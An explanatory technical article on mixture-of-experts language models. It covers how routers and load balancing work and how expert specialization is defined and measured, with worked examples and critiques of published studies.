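# Expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models: its meanings, its measurement, and how to tell useful divergence from collapse

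## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and is trained

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A much smaller network, the router, selects a few experts to process each token (a word or a fragment of one). The largest open language models of 2026 use this design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 104 billion are used to process any one token.

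The word "expert" suggests that each sub-network handles a familiar subject, such as chemistry or law. The origins of the design and what training rewards help explain why this might or might not happen.

### The 1991 idea and the 2017 one

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from a defect of ordinary networks. If one network has to learn several different subtasks, the weight changes that help with one subtask disturb the others, so learning is slow and the result generalizes poorly. Their alternative was a set of small networks plus a gating network, the ancestor of today's router, which gives expert $i$ a proportion $p_i$ of each training case. Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ and compared the blend with the desired output $d$:

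$$E = \lVert d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \rVert^2$$

Under this error each expert learns to cancel whatever the other experts have left over, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues moved the sum outside the square:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert whose error on a case is below the weighted average gets a larger share of that case, and an expert above the average gets a smaller one. That is the sense in which the experts compete. (The simulations used a logarithmic version of this error, which adapts the best-fitting expert fastest early in training.)

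The test problem was to tell four vowels apart from two acoustic measurements, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each expert could draw only a single straight boundary. Mixtures of four or eight such experts divided the problem, with some experts specializing in one easily confused pair of vowels and some in the other. They reached the target error in about half as many passes over the data as conventional networks of similar size, though accuracy on the test speakers was 90% for both. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with a share of effectively zero. This did no harm on a task that needs only two or three boundaries, but the same tendency is a serious problem in big models.

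Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, had a different purpose, which was to save computation. A network can absorb more if it has more parameters, but normally every parameter costs arithmetic on every input. Their gating network keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all other gate values to exactly zero, and an expert with a gate value of zero need not run. They put such a layer inside a recurrent language model and ran four experts at each position in the text. Among models with roughly equal computation, the largest, with 4,096 experts, had 24% lower perplexity than the baseline. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

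The 2017 layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, and training compares the model's prediction from that sum with the right answer. This is close to the blended error that the 1991 paper had abandoned. Experts still compete to be chosen, but those that process the same token are trained jointly, so one can learn to correct another's errors.

### One token through one layer

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In most or all blocks, a mixture-of-experts transformer replaces the feed-forward network with $N$ feed-forward networks and a router. The notation below mostly follows *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026).

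The token reaches the layer as a hidden state $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Attention has already mixed in information about the surrounding text, so the same word in two contexts arrives as two different vectors, and the router can treat them differently. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ with one row per expert:

$$z = Wx$$

The score $z_i$ is then the dot product of $x$ with the row belonging to expert $i$. There is usually nothing more to a router than this; *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the single linear map as standard in open-weight models. The layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, turns their scores into positive weights $p_i$, runs those experts, and adds up the results:

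$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Finally, the model adds $y$ to $x$ and passes the sum to the next block. For example, suppose there are four experts with $k = 2$ and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Only the first two experts run on this token. If the weights come from a softmax over those two scores (exponentiate each, then divide by the total), they are 0.73 and 0.27. Some models instead apply the softmax to all $N$ scores before selecting experts, and others use a different function.

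Inside a typical expert, two matrices read the hidden state, the layer multiplies their results together element by element after a nonlinearity on one of them, and a third matrix writes the product back at the original width:

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_i^{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_i^{\text{up}}x\right)$$

Every layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 12 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 12 in the next. OLMoE, a small open research model that often appears in the literature on specialization, has 16 such layers and runs 8 experts per token in each. Each token therefore passes through 128 experts, and a claim about "the expert" for some kind of text has to specify a layer.

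Two current designs depart from this scheme. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest series, describes models whose first three mixture-of-experts layers choose experts using a fixed hash function of the token's identity. This assignment is not learned and does not depend on context. Kimi K3 uses a variant named LatentMoE. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that LatentMoE's router still reads the full hidden state, but the routed experts work on a compressed copy, which reduces traffic between chips.

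### Total parameters, active parameters and expert size

Because most experts sit idle for any given token, a model has two sizes. Total parameters are all the numbers it stores; active parameters are those that it uses on one token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) works through the count for a model built on an open NVIDIA one. Each of its 23 mixture-of-experts layers has 128 routed experts of 9,977,856 parameters, of which 6 run per token, and one double-sized expert that always runs. The experts hold

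$$(128 \times 9{,}977{,}856 + 19{,}955{,}712) \times 23 \approx 29.8 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Replace the 128 with 6 and the answer is about 1.8 billion. The whole model has 31.7 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, so experts make up 94% of what it stores but only a little over half of what it uses on a token. (The active figure leaves out the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. With them it is 3.75 billion, and published active counts are not always comparable for this sort of reason.)

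The fraction $k/N$, here 6/128 or about 5%, is the routing sparsity. It has fallen as the number of experts has grown. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts per layer in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July 2026, uses 16 of 896 experts per token.

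Such numbers are possible because the experts have become small. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed cutting each expert into $m$ narrower ones and running $m$ times as many, which leaves the parameter count and the computation unchanged but increases the number of possible combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations; after a fourfold split, choosing 8 from 64 allows 4,426,165,368. These narrower experts are called fine-grained. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines their granularity as the width of an expert divided by the width of the ordinary feed-forward network it replaces.

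The argument for small experts was explicitly about specialization, by which Dai and colleagues meant that each expert acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". With only 8 or 16 experts, they reasoned, each one receives a jumble of unrelated tokens and has to store knowledge for all of them. They saw a second obstacle in knowledge that every token needs, since several experts would each learn their own copy of it. So they added shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores:

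$$y = \sum_{s} E_s^{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

The shared experts are supposed to learn the common material so that the routed experts can learn the rest. To keep computation constant, the layer runs one fewer routed expert for each shared expert.

Many models use small experts, but fewer use shared ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) each have one shared expert per layer. OLMoE has none, according to the configurations in *SLEM* (2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B dropped shared experts, leaving common abilities to form among the routed experts.

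| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer ($N$) | Chosen per token ($k$) | $k/N$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |

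### Why routing feeds on itself

Training adjusts the experts and the router together, by gradient descent on the error in predicting the next token. An expert that the router did not choose contributed nothing to the prediction, so it learns nothing from that token. Suppose that one expert starts out, by chance, with slightly higher scores than the rest. It receives more tokens, improves faster, and becomes the better choice on still more tokens, while its neighbours stay close to their random starting weights. (The updates also pull the router's row for an expert and that expert's own input weights in a common direction, which matters for how experts grow apart.)

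Shazeer and colleagues saw this happen in a layer of 256 experts. With no countermeasure, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and the model's test perplexity was 39.8. With any of the balancing penalties they tried, the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7. Making the penalties a hundred times stronger hardly changed perplexity. In that experiment, leaving most of the experts nearly untrained hurt quality, but once the load was roughly balanced, balancing it further did not help. Later papers use the term "routing collapse" for the extreme case, in which a few experts get most of the tokens and the rest are wasted.

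Even load also makes the layer run faster, because large models spread their experts over many chips and the layer cannot finish until the busiest chip does. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, capped the number of tokens each expert could process per batch at the average load times a safety factor. If a token's expert was full, the token skipped the layer and its hidden state passed on unchanged. Fewer than 1% of tokens typically skipped the layer, but only because a penalty kept the load fairly even.

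### Two remedies

That penalty, the auxiliary balancing loss, is still in common use. For each batch of text, let $f_i$ be the share of token assignments that go to expert $i$, and let $P_i$ be the router's probability for expert $i$, averaged over all tokens in the batch. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

If tokens and router probability are both spread evenly across the experts, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, and $N$ times the sum is 1. If the router sends every token to a single expert with certainty, $N$ times the sum is $N$. The share $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, so it has no gradient, but $P_i$ does. The slope of the penalty with respect to $P_i$ is proportional to $f_i$, so the penalty pushes an expert's probability down harder the busier that expert is. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.00001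 and settled on 0.01.

The trouble is that these gradients reach the router along with the ones from prediction, and the two can pull in opposite directions. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a larger $\lambda$ can damage the main task where balancing conflicts with specialization. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoided the conflict by taking balance out of the objective. Their method, loss-free balancing, gives each expert a bias $b_i$ and selects the experts with the highest $z_i + b_i$. After each batch a simple rule changes the bias:

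$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

An expert with more than its even share of the load becomes a little harder to select next time, and one with less becomes a little easier. The bias affects only selection; the weights $p_i$ in the sum still come from the original scores. A step size $\gamma$ of 0.001 worked well. At 0.0001 the load stayed uneven for too long early in training, and at 0.01 the biases fluctuated late in training.

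To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure of imbalance, MaxVio (for "maximal violation"):

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{load of the busiest expert}}{\text{average load}} - 1$$

A MaxVio of zero means perfect balance. The highest possible value is $N/k - 1$, which is 7 for OLMoE, and the unbalanced layer from 2017 would have scored 16.8. Loss-free balancing gave much better balance than the auxiliary loss and slightly better perplexity. In a model with 1 billion parameters, MaxVio was 0.72 with the auxiliary loss and 0.04 with loss-free balancing, while perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50. At 3 billion parameters, MaxVio fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. DeepSeek-V4 uses the bias rule with $\gamma = 0.001$ and adds a very weak auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

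The training objective has a term for predicting the next token and, in many models, a term for balancing load across experts. Neither term uses subject labels. The balancing term depends only on totals over a batch. A router that sent all chemistry to one expert and all contract law to another would satisfy it perfectly if the two subjects were equally common, but so would a router that assigned tokens at random. Whether trained experts line up with subjects that people would recognize is an empirical question.

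## What "specialization" can mean

Papers use "specialization" to mean several things, so whether experts specialize depends on which meaning is intended. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents the usual explanation for the success of mixture-of-experts models as a hypothesis that experts specialize in "different parts of the input data distribution or different types of computation". These are two separate claims, one about which tokens reach an expert and the other about what the expert does with them. Anyone who hopes to delete or extract part of a model needs a third claim, about what the model loses without a given expert.

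### Three senses and a weaker one

Routing specialization is the degree to which the router's choices depend on the kind of input. If we sort the text into kinds, such as code and prose, we can write $P(i \mid c)$ for the share of tokens of kind $c$ that go to expert $i$. The layer has no routing specialization if each expert's share is the same for every kind, and it has more as the shares differ more between kinds.

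Functional specialization concerns the experts themselves. Experts $i$ and $j$ differ in function if $E_i(x) \neq E_j(x)$ for the hidden states $x$ that occur in the layer. Measuring this means running both experts on the same tokens, including tokens the router would never send to one of them. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, do this for every pair of experts in a layer. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) applies a similar idea to image classifiers and records which expert makes the smallest error on each image, regardless of which one the gate would have picked.

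Causal specialization is about dependence. Let $L(c)$ be the model's error on text of kind $c$ and $L_{-i}(c)$ its error without expert $i$. The harm from removing the expert is

$$\Delta_i(c) = L_{-i}(c) - L(c)$$

and the expert is causally specialized if this harm is much larger for some kinds than for others. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, put several measures of specialization on a common scale by dividing a difference by a sum. Applied to harm, their formula gives

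$$\frac{\Delta_i(\text{code}) - \Delta_i(\text{prose})}{\Delta_i(\text{code}) + \Delta_i(\text{prose})}$$

which is 1 if only code suffers, −1 if only prose suffers and 0 if both suffer equally.

A researcher can "remove" an expert in two ways. One is to silence it, so that tokens still go to it but it adds nothing to the hidden state. The other is to bar the router from choosing it, so that its tokens go to the next-best expert. Silencing shows how much the model uses the expert's output, while barring shows whether another expert could take its place, so the two methods can give opposite results.

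Comparing two experts' weights is easier than any of this, but it establishes less, because experts with different weights can compute the same function. An OLMoE expert, for example, has 1,024 internal neurons (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, *The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026). Reordering those neurons, by shuffling the rows of $W^{\text{gate}}$ and $W^{\text{up}}$ and the columns of $W^{\text{down}}$ in the same way, moves nearly every number in the matrices but changes none of the outputs. Weights can also differ only in directions that no hidden state ever takes, in which case the difference never affects the outputs.

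### Four experts and two kinds of text

Take a layer with four experts that sends each token to one of them, and a body of text that is half code and half prose. The router might divide the text in any of these ways:

| Case | Code goes to | Prose goes to | Mutual information | Balancing loss | MaxVio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | all four, a quarter each | all four, a quarter each | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
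| B | experts 1 and 2, half each | experts 3 and 4, half each | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| C | expert 1 | expert 1 | 0 bits | 4 | 3 |
| D | expert 1 | expert 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |

Mutual information is how much one learns about the kind of text from knowing which expert processed a token. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, compute it from a table of counts. With $S$ for the selected expert and $C$ for the kind of text,

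$$I(S;C) = H(S) + H(C) - H(S,C)$$

where $H$ is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$. In case B each expert processes a quarter of the tokens, so $H(S)$ is 2 bits. The two kinds are equally common, so $H(C)$ is 1 bit. Only four of the eight combinations of expert and kind occur, each a quarter of the time, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. No routing could score higher, because the difference between code and prose is only one bit to begin with. In case A all eight combinations are equally common, the joint entropy is 3 bits, and the result is 0. Case C gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and case D gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

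The balancing loss is $N\sum f_i P_i$ from the previous section, without its weight $\lambda$. If the router's average probabilities match the actual shares, so that $P_i = f_i$, the loss in case D is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. The busiest expert in case D carries half of the tokens, twice the even share of a quarter, so MaxVio is 2 − 1 = 1. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) converts MaxVio into the busiest expert's share of all tokens, $(\text{MaxVio}+1)\,k/N$, which is 25% in cases A and B, 100% in C and 50% in D.

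Load balance and routing specialization vary independently. A router that sorts text among experts can load them evenly (B) or unevenly (D), and so can a router that doesn't sort text (A and C, respectively).

Case D has the maximum mutual information even though two of its four experts are idle. This is a counterexample to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' claim that mutual information is higher the more equitably the gate distributes the work. Their separate measure of expert use, the entropy of the average gate probabilities, distinguishes D from the other cases. It is 2 bits in A and B, 1 bit in D and 0 in C.

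In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) also measure idleness and specialization separately. They trained small modular networks on synthetic data that followed known rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and gave each network as many modules as rules. In one example, one module never activates and another covers two rules. If there are four equally common rules and the module choices are sharp, this scores 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, with a quarter of the modules unused.

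A single share can also mislead. *OLMoE* (2024) defines an expert's "domain specialization" as the proportion of a domain's tokens that go to it. By that definition, expert 1 in case C is 100% specialized in both code and prose. An expert's share of one domain is informative only when compared with its share of other domains.

### Cases that separate the senses

If the four experts in case B are exact copies of one another, routing specialization is at its maximum and functional specialization is zero. Preventing the router from choosing expert 1 changes nothing, because its tokens go to a copy. Setting expert 1's output to zero instead removes the feed-forward step for half of the code tokens and leaves prose unaffected. This difference between code and prose comes entirely from the routing, although it looks like strong causal specialization.

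Identical experts would also get a misleading score on one published measure of function. Herbst and colleagues look at which next tokens an expert's output makes more likely, and score how far these differ from the layer's average (0 for no difference, 1 for no overlap). They call this functional specialization, but they compute it on the tokens each expert actually receives. The four copies in case B could therefore score well above zero, because some receive code and others receive prose. Herbst and colleagues also report a score for the incoming tokens. One OLMoE expert, which closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the tokens it promotes. The gap suggests a real difference in function but doesn't prove it, because the incoming tokens, though ordinary, mostly occur inside LaTeX, and their hidden states carry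 that context.

Suppose case A now has four very different networks and a router that picks one uniformly at random for each token. Functional specialization is high and mutual information is zero. If the networks differ in ways that matter equally for code and prose, removing one harms both equally, so there is no causal specialization either. Suppose instead that all four process prose in the same way but only expert 1 can match brackets. The router still sends expert 1 a quarter of the tokens of each kind, but removing it harms only code, so there is causal specialization without routing specialization.

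So in general, no sense of specialization implies another. The one narrow exception is that if blocking an expert makes the model perform worse, that expert must differ in function from whatever replaced it.

Experts can also back each other up. In case B, suppose experts 1 and 2 are copies of each other and 3 and 4 are different. Barring either 1 or 2 alone has no effect, but barring both ruins the code. Tests on one expert at a time would miss this. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) points out the same problem in neuroscience, where studies of single lesions can be insufficient or even biased evidence about what a brain region does.

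Their own experiments suggest that a network's architecture is not a reliable guide to what its modules do. They built networks from two modules, gave each module its own image of a digit, and varied the number of connections between the two. Networks that scored above 0.4 on a standard index of separateness, which has a maximum of 0.5, still showed only weak specialization. Probing the modules, ablating them and correlating their activity all gave the same result. Strong specialization appeared only when the modules were almost disconnected.

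Routing specialization is hard to define in some designs. In Soft MoE, every expert receives weighted blends of all the tokens, so it makes little sense to ask which tokens an expert specializes in. *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) instead tests whether a small set of experts, chosen for each input, is enough for a correct prediction when the rest are disabled. This notion of specialization is also causal, but it concerns whether the chosen experts are sufficient rather than how much harm removing them does. Any top-$k$ layer passes the test trivially for a single token, because the other experts are already inactive.

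#### Routing with nothing learned

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a fixed lookup table, as DeepSeek-V4 now does in its first three expert layers. They compared several rules for filling the table, in a model of Reddit conversations with 64 experts in one layer:

| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary network, no experts) | 24.90 |
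| Position in the sequence | 25.07 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Current token, at random | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread apart | 23.17 |
| Current token, balanced for frequency | 23.16 |
| The token to be predicted | 1.97 |

Each rule sorts its own category perfectly. The position rule has as much mutual information with position as its loads allow, yet it performed no better than having no experts. The last rule reveals the answer, so the model has little left to predict. How strictly a router sorts is therefore a poor guide to whether the sorting is useful.

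The token rules also show that routing specialization need not be learned. A random table sorts vocabulary items perfectly, and its routing even has a little mutual information with the distinction between code and prose, because some tokens, such as curly brackets, occur mostly in code. The experts must still have learned different functions, since 64 copies of one function would be equivalent to the ordinary network, which did worse.

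Sending similar tokens to the same expert is the rule closest to the everyday idea of a specialist, but it performed worst of the four current-token rules. Roller and colleagues suggest that the fine distinctions are between similar tokens, and that separate experts handle these distinctions better. The learned router of *Switch Transformers* scored 23.65 in the same setting, worse than a random table (lower is better). However, it won by 31.76 to 32.32 on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,739 items.

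#### An expert that adds almost nothing

Even an expert that the router selects often can contribute very little. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert's output may be close to zero, so they rank an expert's tokens by $p_i\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state.

Suppose expert 1 in case B adds nothing to the output. The mutual information is still 1 bit, and expert 1 still differs in function from expert 2. Silencing expert 1 changes nothing for any kind of text, so it has no causal specialization by that test. Barring the router from choosing it might change a lot, because its tokens would then go to an expert that does add something.

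### Categories, units and chance

Any measure of routing specialization starts with a list of categories, and the choice of categories can determine the result. Suppose expert 1 receives all punctuation, expert 2 all names, expert 3 all numbers and expert 4 everything else, and each of these token classes makes up a quarter of the code and a quarter of the prose. The mutual information between expert and subject (code or prose) is then zero, but between expert and token class it is 2 bits, the maximum for four experts.

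Real categories raise the same difficulty. When Herbst and colleagues group the vocabulary into 10 broad clusters, the LaTeX expert's output score is 0.049, but it rises to 0.349 with 5,000 narrow clusters. Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert typically serves a collection of narrow, unrelated features. If so, a test for one broad subject per expert would fail even though the routing is orderly.

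The format of a task matters as well as its subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the neurons across all the experts in a layer that contribute most to each kind of text. Two samples with the same content category and format shared 61% to 67% of these neurons on average, while multiple-choice and free-form samples from the same content category shared only 35%. A study that compared multiple-choice medicine with free-form code could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference in subject. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the rules themselves, which isn't possible for ordinary text.

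How specialized an expert appears also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose that a router sends each whole document to one expert, chosen at random. Every document looks extremely specialized because all its tokens go to one expert, but over the whole corpus, expert and subject are unrelated. Counting by vocabulary item can hide how routing depends on context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that identical tokens used 86% different experts depending on context, a difference that disappears in an average over all occurrences of a word.

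For a chatbot, measured specialization can also depend on whether one examines the prompt or the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. While the model was reading the two texts, its later layers used nearly the same experts for both. As it wrote its answer to the question, its choice of experts moved away from the pattern for the Wimbledon passage. In a causal test, keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's error on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially once generated text was included.

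Finally, a score should be compared with a chance level, which differs between models. *OLMoE* puts the chance level at 12.5% of a domain's tokens per expert for its own model, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, and at 25% for Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. An expert that receives 25% of biology tokens is therefore at twice the chance level in OLMoE but at chance in Mixtral.

Small samples add apparent specialization of their own. If routing is independent of the kind of text, $n$ independent tokens still give an average mutual information of about

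$$\frac{(N-1)(M-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

for $N$ experts, one per token, and $M$ kinds. With 64 experts, three kinds and 1,000 tokens this is 0.09 bits. Herbst and colleagues correct for the same effect in their own scores by simulating an expert that draws its tokens at random from the layer's average, and subtracting the result.

*Elastic MoE* (2025) measured a mutual information of 0.047 between experts and three kinds of task, which rose to 0.063 with a new training method. The paper treats the rise as a sign that experts take on distinct functional roles. But mutual information measures only which experts receive which tokens. Even with the new method, routing was almost unrelated to task, since the maximum for three equally common kinds would be 1.58 bits (1.10 in natural units).

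The same result can make experts look specialized or unspecialized, depending on the baseline. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection in gpt-oss-20b and assigned them to about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. The experts therefore seem scattered compared with an expert on a single subject, whose features would all be in one cluster, but they are more coherent than chance, since random assignment would give 16.6 clusters. Lasy and colleagues accept both points and treat the result as evidence for many small specialties rather than one broad one.

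### Which sense each purpose needs

People want experts to specialize for different reasons, and evidence of specialization in one sense may be irrelevant to a given purpose. If the aim is only to keep every chip busy, load balance is enough, and the experts don't need to specialize in any sense.

Efficient use of parameters requires functional specialization, because storing the same function in several experts wastes memory. Omi and colleagues object to experts that learn redundant knowledge for this reason. Functional specialization is not quite sufficient, because the router also has to send tokens to experts that process them better than the others would. With the die-rolling router, the experts compute different functions, but tokens reach the right one only by luck. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* identifies the expert with the lowest error, and comparing that expert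 with the router's choice would test the routing directly.

The categories need not be ones a person could name. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes five routing designs whose perplexities were equivalent to within one point, so quite different ways of dividing the work may perform about equally well.

Interpretability needs nameable categories. A label such as "legal text" is accurate if the router sends the expert legal text and little else, which is routing specialization. A label such as "closes brackets" describes what the expert computes, so it needs evidence about function. Predicting what happens when the expert fails also requires causal evidence.

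The aim of making modules removable depends on the causal sense, and it has two versions. One is to shrink a model for a single use, which only requires finding experts that the use does not need. *OLMoE* points out that removing an expert that is never used for a domain does not affect performance there. In case D, a prose-only model could drop experts 1, 3 and 4. *Mod-Squad* (2022) trains a vision model for high mutual information between tasks and experts, then extracts a small sub-network for each task with no loss of performance.

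Deleting an ability is harder. Removing expert 1 in case D doesn't affect prose, but the router will now send code to one of the other three experts. Whether the model can still write code depends on what those experts compute, which the routing table doesn't show.

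## Whether experts divide text by subject, token or task

In 2024 the developers of three open models gave conflicting accounts of how routers divide text. According to Herbst and colleagues, the Mixtral and OpenMoE papers found that routing follows individual tokens and syntax, while *OLMoE* found experts that specialize in broad subjects, such as code. These findings all came from counting which experts the router chose. More recent work also examines what an expert does with its tokens and which of its neurons are responsible.

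*OLMoE* has a measure for each side of the dispute. One is the domain specialization defined in the previous section, for a subject $c$. The other is the same share for a single vocabulary item $v$, wherever it occurs. With $N_c$ or $N_v$ for the number of tokens, and $N_{i,c}$ or $N_{i,v}$ for those that go to expert $i$, the two are

$$\text{domain}_i(c) = \frac{N_{i,c}}{N_c}, \qquad \text{vocabulary}_i(v) = \frac{N_{i,v}}{N_v}$$

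A high value of either can't settle the matter, because subjects differ in vocabulary. If routing depended on nothing but the token's identity, an expert would still have subject preferences, namely

$$\text{domain}_i(c) = \sum_v P(v \mid c)\,\text{vocabulary}_i(v)$$

where $P(v \mid c)$ is the share of the subject's tokens that are $v$. Imagine an expert that takes every occurrence of "patent" and nothing else. If that word makes up 2% of the tokens in patent filings, the expert gets 2% of patent filings and almost nothing from other text, so it looks like a (small) patent specialist. To show that subject matters in its own right, one has to compare the same tokens in different subjects.

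### Clean neurons

Herbst and colleagues think both sides are partly wrong. In their view, an expert does a narrow job, such as closing LaTeX brackets, which may come up mostly in one subject but is only a small part of it.

Their argument starts with neurons, the individual entries of the vector inside an expert after the two matrices applied to the hidden state and before the matrix that produces the output. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If experts specialize narrowly, their neurons might respond to fewer.

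To test this they took six mixture-of-experts models, six ordinary ("dense") models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX, 20 of code, and 10 of text in general, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples ($y=1$) and half negative ($y=0$), and ranked neurons by how differently they respond to the two halves:

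$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on only the top $k$ neurons and tested it on held-out tokens. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are positive) with recall (the share of positive tokens that the probe flags). In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did about as well as 64. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and needed more neurons to catch up. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

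This comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways.

One problem with the comparison is that OLMoE gets more attempts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result found anywhere in the model, which is the best of 32 layers for OLMo-7B but the best of 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts for OLMoE. Suppose that every probe is really 90% accurate and the one that does best on the held-out tokens is reported. With even load, an OLMoE expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those, about 156, are held out. By luck alone, the best of 1,024 such probes would score about 97%, while the best of 32 probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 92%. Luck could therefore account for a gap of about five points, but not a very large one. Even a gap that wasn't due to luck would show only that a clean neuron exists somewhere in the model, which is little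 evidence about the typical expert.

An expert's probe also runs only on the tokens that the router has sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues balance positive and negative examples before this filtering step. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that labels every token positive, using no information from the neurons, has precision 0.9 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.95. On a balanced set, the same probe would score 0.67. Picking the best expert for each concept therefore tends to favor experts with the most lopsided input, and much of a high score could come from the routing. Running the dense models' probes on the same filtered tokens would help.

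I would keep the probing result, since the router and the expert together seem to isolate narrow concepts, but it is weak evidence that the neurons are cleaner.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe whole experts. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they searched two million tokens of text for the 40 snippets in which the expert added the longest vector to the hidden state. The language model read 20 of these, along with the next tokens that the expert's output made most likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. The researchers used a second prompt to test the label on ten of the remaining snippets mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer. Most labels scored an F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for accepting every snippet.

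Some of the labels name subjects. One OLMoE expert in layer 4 works mostly on patents and legal citations, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Others describe operations on word parts or grammar. A layer-1 expert completes chemical suffixes such as the end of "glutamine", and an expert in Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 continues phrases after "and" or "or".

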